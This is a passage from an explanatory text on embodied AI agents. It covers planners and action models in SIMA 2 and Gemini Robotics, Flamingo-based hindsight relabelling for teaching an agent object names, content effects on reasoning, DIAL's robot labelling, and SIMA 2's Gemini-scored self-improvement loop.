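The need for speed is also why the SIMA Team used Flash-Lite instead of the more capable Gemini Pro. To get the advantages of both, the team tried Pro as a separate planner. At regular intervals, Pro looked at recent video and gave SIMA 2 instructions in ordinary language. It also wrote itself a summary each turn so that it could keep track of a task after earlier images had dropped out of memory. Together, the two models built a campfire by following a complex diagram. The team presents this as a demonstration, without success rates, so it does not show how much the planner helped.

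This arrangement is close to the Planner and Actor of 2022, but the new planner can see, so it doesn't need a Reporter to describe what happened. It can also run more slowly, because a faster model controls the body. The team expects to benefit from better versions of Gemini as soon as they appear, since a new planner can instruct the same SIMA 2.

Google DeepMind's robots use a similar division. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combined a vision-language model for reasoning with a vision-language-action model, which takes images and instructions and produces movements. The reasoning model's successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, came out in July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it plans multi-step tasks, leaves the movements to an action model and tracks progress on video. It can also plan ahead while the robot is moving, which reduces the delay that made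 the 2022 Planner slow to work with.

A separate planner can coordinate more than one body. Google Cloud's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* documentation describes a model that directs both robots and software tools. The technology site The Gadgeteer reports that the model can run a Google search when it lacks a fact, so some information-gathering no longer involves the robot. Google DeepMind can also update the action model separately from the planner. In November 2026 it released a new action model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as its most capable so far.

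Separating the planner from the action model also makes mistakes easier to trace. If the planner names the wrong object, a person can see the error in the instruction. If the instruction was right, the fault lies with the action model. A single model can write out its reasoning, as SIMA 2 does, but its movements may not follow from what it wrote. However, a separate planner needs information about what the action model can do, which the earliest language-model planners lacked.

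Some robots divide the work further, between parts that communicate in numbers because sentences would be too slow and too vague to keep a robot upright. In *CLIFT* (2026), an action model sets target positions for the joints of a humanoid robot's arms and hands, but only a walking speed and direction for its legs. A separate controller, trained with RL, turns these targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced. The action model plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, which is too long to wait before correcting a stumble.

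## Can a vision-language model teach an agent what words refer to?

In the VLM paper, Sumers and colleagues started with an agent that could already lift things but didn't know their names. Their vision-language model described the agent's behaviour, as a Reporter does, but they used the descriptions to train the agent instead of passing them to a Planner.

### Relabelling an attempt

Hindsight relabelling gives a recorded attempt a new instruction that describes what the agent actually did. If an agent is told to lift a plane but picks up a banana, relabelling the failed attempt "lift a banana" makes it a good example of how to do that. The technique comes from RL, where an untrained agent so rarely reaches its goal that most attempts earn no reward.

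Formally, each goal g has a test f_g(s), which equals 1 if the situation s meets the goal and 0 if it doesn't. A relabelling function m takes the situation at the end of an attempt and returns a goal that the situation meets:

- f_g(s) = 1, where g = m(s)

For the banana, m(s) could be "lift a banana" or "lift something yellow". The function m is hard to compute because no general rule turns the state of a simulated room into a suitable sentence. The researchers replaced m with Flamingo, a 2022 DeepMind VLM with 80 billion parameters. Flamingo receives only the image that the agent sees, so its answer meets the condition only if it describes the object correctly.

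The method has four steps:

1. The researchers trained an agent by behavioural cloning on recordings of people in Playhouse, a simulated home. They left out every episode that mentioned a target word, so the agent learned to lift things without learning what "plane" meant.
2. They put the agent in a room with the target objects, told it to "lift an object" and recorded about 10,000 attempts. They discarded the 3% or so in which it lifted nothing within two minutes.
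3. They gave Flamingo the last image of each attempt with the question "What is this object?" The answer, with "Lift a" in front of it, became the new instruction.
4. They retrained the agent by behavioural cloning on the relabelled recordings, using only the last five seconds of each.

The retrained agent no longer needs Flamingo. It has 57 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many.

The method still depends on people for the motor skill, since the agent learned to lift from human recordings. The task also has to be recognisable from one image. A picture of a held banana shows what the agent lifted, but not whether it walked round the table first. Sumers and colleagues suggest labelling pairs of images or whole videos to teach longer tasks.

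### Names and colours

The first test used ten objects, including a plane, a racket and a pear. For the second, the researchers used five of these objects and gave each a random colour in every episode. They labelled the same recordings twice, once with the original question and once with "What color is this object?", and trained a separate agent on each set of labels. Flamingo's prompt contained no examples, which is what the VLM paper means by "zero-shot".

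| Test | Before retraining | With Flamingo's labels | With perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, ten objects | 7.1% | 64.4% | 97.9% |
| Names, five objects | 19.6% | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Colours, five objects | 18.4% | 80.6% | 99.5% |

Random choice would give 10% in the first test and 20% in the others, so the agent started with no useful knowledge of the words. The perfect labels from the simulator brought success close to 100%, so the recordings contained enough to learn from, and the shortfall with Flamingo came from its labels.

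In the colour test, adding one word to the question changed which feature the labels described, and no one had to record new behaviour or write new descriptions.

In the ten-object test, only 54.7% of the labels contained the object's usual name. The simulator draws a cube around a held object, and Flamingo often described the cube instead of the object. About 400 of its 11,051 answers called the object a cube that was "a child of" the camera, a phrase used in programming 3D scenes.

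Even with a list of the ten possible objects, the object detector OWL-ViT named the held object only 7.2% of the time on a sample of 300 recordings, compared with 54.8% for Flamingo. OWL-ViT worked as expected on real photographs, so the researchers suspect that the simulator's graphics were the problem.

### Food, toys and John Doe

A category such as food is harder to recognise in an image than a colour is. The next test used five foods and five toys, and the agent had to lift either a food or a toy, as requested. It succeeded 46.0% of the time before retraining, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 60.8% after retraining on labels that Flamingo produced without being given examples.

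The food in the simulator looked like toy food. Of Flamingo's 10,002 answers, 8,726 identified the object only as a toy, 33 only as food, and 1,096 as both.

Examples in the prompt largely solved this. With three labelled images of a carrot and three of a robot, the agent's success rose to 73.3%. Adding lemons and dice raised it to 82.8%, and it levelled off at about 85% as the researchers added the other six objects. Flamingo therefore needed to see only four of the ten objects to label the rest nearly as well as if it had seen them too. The researchers' explanation, which the results support, is that the examples helped it adjust to the graphics, while its knowledge of what counts as food came from its original training.

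They then tried categories that existed only in the prompt. In one version, a fictional John Doe liked food and disliked toys. In the other, he liked robots, planes, carrots, lemons and bananas, and disliked the other five objects. The recordings and the 30 example images were unchanged, but the question was now whether John Doe would like the object. The retrained agent succeeded 76.7% of the time when he liked only food, and 64.2% when he liked some of each. Guessing would again give 50%.

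Flamingo's accuracy on individual toys helps explain the difference. John Doe disliked cars in both versions, but Flamingo labelled them correctly 91% of the time in the first and 46% in the second. It labelled planes correctly 85% of the time in both, although his opinion of them had changed. Flamingo's difficulty therefore went beyond answers that contradicted the usual categories. Once John Doe liked some toys and disliked others, Flamingo had to treat each object separately instead of answering from its category. That would be harder even for a model with no prior idea of food and toys, because one short rule had become a list of ten cases. The experiment can't separate the effects of familiar categories and a simpler rule.

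### A parallel in logical reasoning

Dasgupta had already studied how familiar content affects a model's reasoning. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) tested Chinchilla, the language model in the Planner paper, on logic problems with the same structure but different content. Some problems agreed with common beliefs, some contradicted them, and some used nonsense words. A later version, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), compared five language models with nearly 1,000 people.

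The easiest of the three tasks in both versions was to complete a comparison, such as saying what follows about seas if puddles are bigger than seas. In the 2024 version, people and models did well on this task whatever the content. In the 2022 version, Chinchilla was not shown the two possible answers, and it beat chance only when the right answer was also true in the real world. The size of the effect of content can therefore depend on how researchers present the question.

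The second task was to judge whether an argument was valid. If all students read and some people who read write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays. People often accept this argument because the conclusion is believable, but they are more likely to reject an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors. The models showed the same bias. Dasgupta and colleagues' regression for Chinchilla implies that the model judged 75% of arguments correctly when the believability of the conclusion favored the right answer and 44% when it favored the wrong one, with 48 arguments in each group.

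The third was the Wason selection task, in which a person must decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. If the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", the right choices are "beer" and "16". Most people find the same problem much harder with arbitrary content. In this study, the participants as a whole did no better than chance (one in six). The slowest 15% chose correctly on roughly 38% of realistic rules and 16% of arbitrary ones. The models generally outperformed the people. They also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, though the difference was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

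Lampinen and colleagues propose two possible causes of the effect. Models may copy reasoning errors from human text, or they may learn to assign higher probability to believable statements because most of their training text is believable. The study does not establish which explanation is correct.

Flamingo's results with John Doe resemble these findings, since the model also did better when a task fitted a familiar pattern. But John Doe's preferences didn't contradict any belief about the world, and labelling them didn't require judging logical validity, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the two results have the same cause. The models behind both results date from 2022 to 2024, so either effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

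### Why better labels produced a worse agent

In another version of the ten-object test, the researchers put 32 labelled images in Flamingo's prompt. Label accuracy, the share of all recorded attempts that Flamingo labelled correctly, rose from 54.7% to 77.2%. But the agent trained on these labels succeeded 52.9% of the time, down from 64.4%.

The incorrect labels explain this. Without examples, Flamingo often gave irrelevant answers, such as "a laser pointer" or "a bottle of beer". With examples, it almost always named one of the ten objects, even when it had to guess. If the main object was hard to recognise, Flamingo often named one in the background.

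The table shows 100 hypothetical attempts. The numbers of correct labels are rounded from the experiment's results, but the split between wrong and irrelevant labels is illustrative. Label precision is the number of correct labels divided by the number of labels that name a task object.

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 55 | 77 |
| Wrong labels (another task object) | 8 | 22 |
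| Irrelevant labels | 37 | 1 |
| Label accuracy | 55 / 100 = 55% | 77 / 100 = 77% |
| Label precision | 55 / 63 = 87% | 77 / 99 = 78% |

An irrelevant label wastes a recording but does little other harm. An agent that learns to lift a carrot on hearing "lift a bottle of beer" does no worse on a test that never mentions beer. But if it learns to lift a carrot on hearing "lift a racket", that conflicts with the correct examples of rackets.

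The one clear benefit of the examples was that they made Flamingo's confidence a better guide to whether a label was right. When the researchers dropped the least confident half of the labels, success rose from 52.9% to 78.6%. Without examples, the same filter raised it only from 64.4% to 66.1%. Since 77 of every 100 labels were correct, keeping only 50 meant discarding at least 27 correct ones, so removing the wrong labels was worth losing a considerable amount of good data.

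Sumers and colleagues then fitted a regression to the success rates for individual objects. Apart from a small adjustment for each object, and with every quantity written as a fraction, it predicts:

- success = −0.70 + 1.44 × precision + 0.16 × accuracy

An increase of 10 percentage points in precision is therefore associated with about 14 more points of success, compared with fewer than 2 for the same increase in accuracy. In the imagined example, the 22-point gain in accuracy would add about 3.5 points of success, but the 9.5-point loss of precision would subtract about 14.

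This is weak evidence for a general rule. The regression has only 40 data points, from ten objects and four sets of labels, all from one VLM, one lifting task and the same recordings. The relationship also can't be linear everywhere, since even perfectly precise labels would be of little use if there were only two or three of them. But another result also supports the rule. In the sample of 300 recordings, Flamingo without examples correctly labelled only 14% of carrots and 11% of books, yet the agent trained on its labels did well above chance on all ten objects.

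Whether a label is irrelevant also depends on what people will later ask the agent to do. The label "lift a cube" was harmless because no one tested the agent on cubes, but almost any false label could mislead an agent that has to follow any instruction.

### Labels for a real robot

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, had already used machine-generated labels on a real robot. They had 80,000 recordings of people operating the robot remotely in an office kitchen, each labelled with one of 551 standard commands. People had written free-form descriptions for only 2,800 of them, or 3.5%. The researchers' method, DIAL, extended this richer language to the remaining recordings.

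They first used the human descriptions to adapt CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP then compared the first and last images of each recording with 18,719 candidate instructions, some written by people and some by GPT-3. CLIP could only choose from this list, whereas Flamingo wrote its own labels. Flamingo also needed no human descriptions of the agent's behaviour for its simplest tests.

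The researchers tested the robot on 60 instructions that were not in its training data, such as picking up the leftmost can. It succeeded in 60.0% of 80 trials, compared with 42.5% when it trained on the same recordings without CLIP's labels. Rewording the training instructions without looking at the images lowered success to between 27.5% and 33.8%. More varied language therefore helped only when it matched what the robot had done.

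DIAL also had to balance the number of labels against their quality. The researchers kept a label only if CLIP's confidence was above a minimum, and people checked a sample to see how many labels were correct.

| Minimum confidence | Labels kept | True labels | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| 0.20 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| 0.30 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

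Raising the minimum from 0.10 to 0.20 removed more than two-thirds of the labels and improved the robot's performance. This agrees with the VLM paper's finding that fewer, more reliable labels can be better. The difference between 60.0% and 56.3% is only three trials, so the results don't show whether the strictest filter removed too many labels.

Relabeling the recordings could not add new movements to them, and Xiao and colleagues found that the robot sometimes failed when an instruction seemed to need a new motor skill. CLIP and the human annotators labeled each recording from only its first and last images, so their labels left out how the robot had done the task.

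### From describing attempts to scoring them

By 2025, Google DeepMind routinely used Gemini models to add descriptions to recordings of people playing when it prepared data for SIMA 2, its agent for 3D games. Some players also described their own recordings afterwards. The SIMA Team notes that a description written in hindsight has no causal link to what the player intended, which is one reason it also recorded Setters and Solvers, where the instruction came before the play.

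SIMA 2's self-improvement loop gives the VLM a different job. Flamingo described what an agent had done, whatever the original instruction. In the loop, Gemini judges whether the agent did what it was asked:

1. One Gemini model looks at the current scene and sets a task that the agent can probably manage.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives it a score from 0 to 100, taking into account whether the agent completed the task and whether it did anything unnecessary. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
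4. The agent trains on the scored attempts, and the process repeats.

The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. To measure improvement separately from the choice of tasks, it first used a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 at first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it scored above 50 points on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

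These scores came from the same Gemini-based judge that guided the training, so its errors could affect both the agent and the measurement. If the judge misses a success, the agent loses a useful example. If it scores a failure as a success, the agent learns the wrong behaviour for an instruction. These false positives could be worse here than in a single round of labelling, because the agent starts the next round having already learned from them and may repeat the same behaviour.

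The team adjusted the scoring instructions to match people's preferences on a small set of recorded attempts. This reduces the risk, but an agent that keeps changing may start to behave in ways those attempts don't cover. A test in ASKA provides better evidence. People gave the improved agent instructions for working through the game's sequence of tools and buildings, and it built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2. This result did not depend on Gemini's scores, but it is a single demonstration.

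The team also ran the loop in worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that produces a realistic scene and updates it as the agent moves. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, where its scores often rose by 25 points or more, and it then did better on most of the test tasks in natural scenes. Gemini again scored the attempts, this time from the video alone, because a generated world doesn't come with a list of objects and positions that a program could use to check the result.
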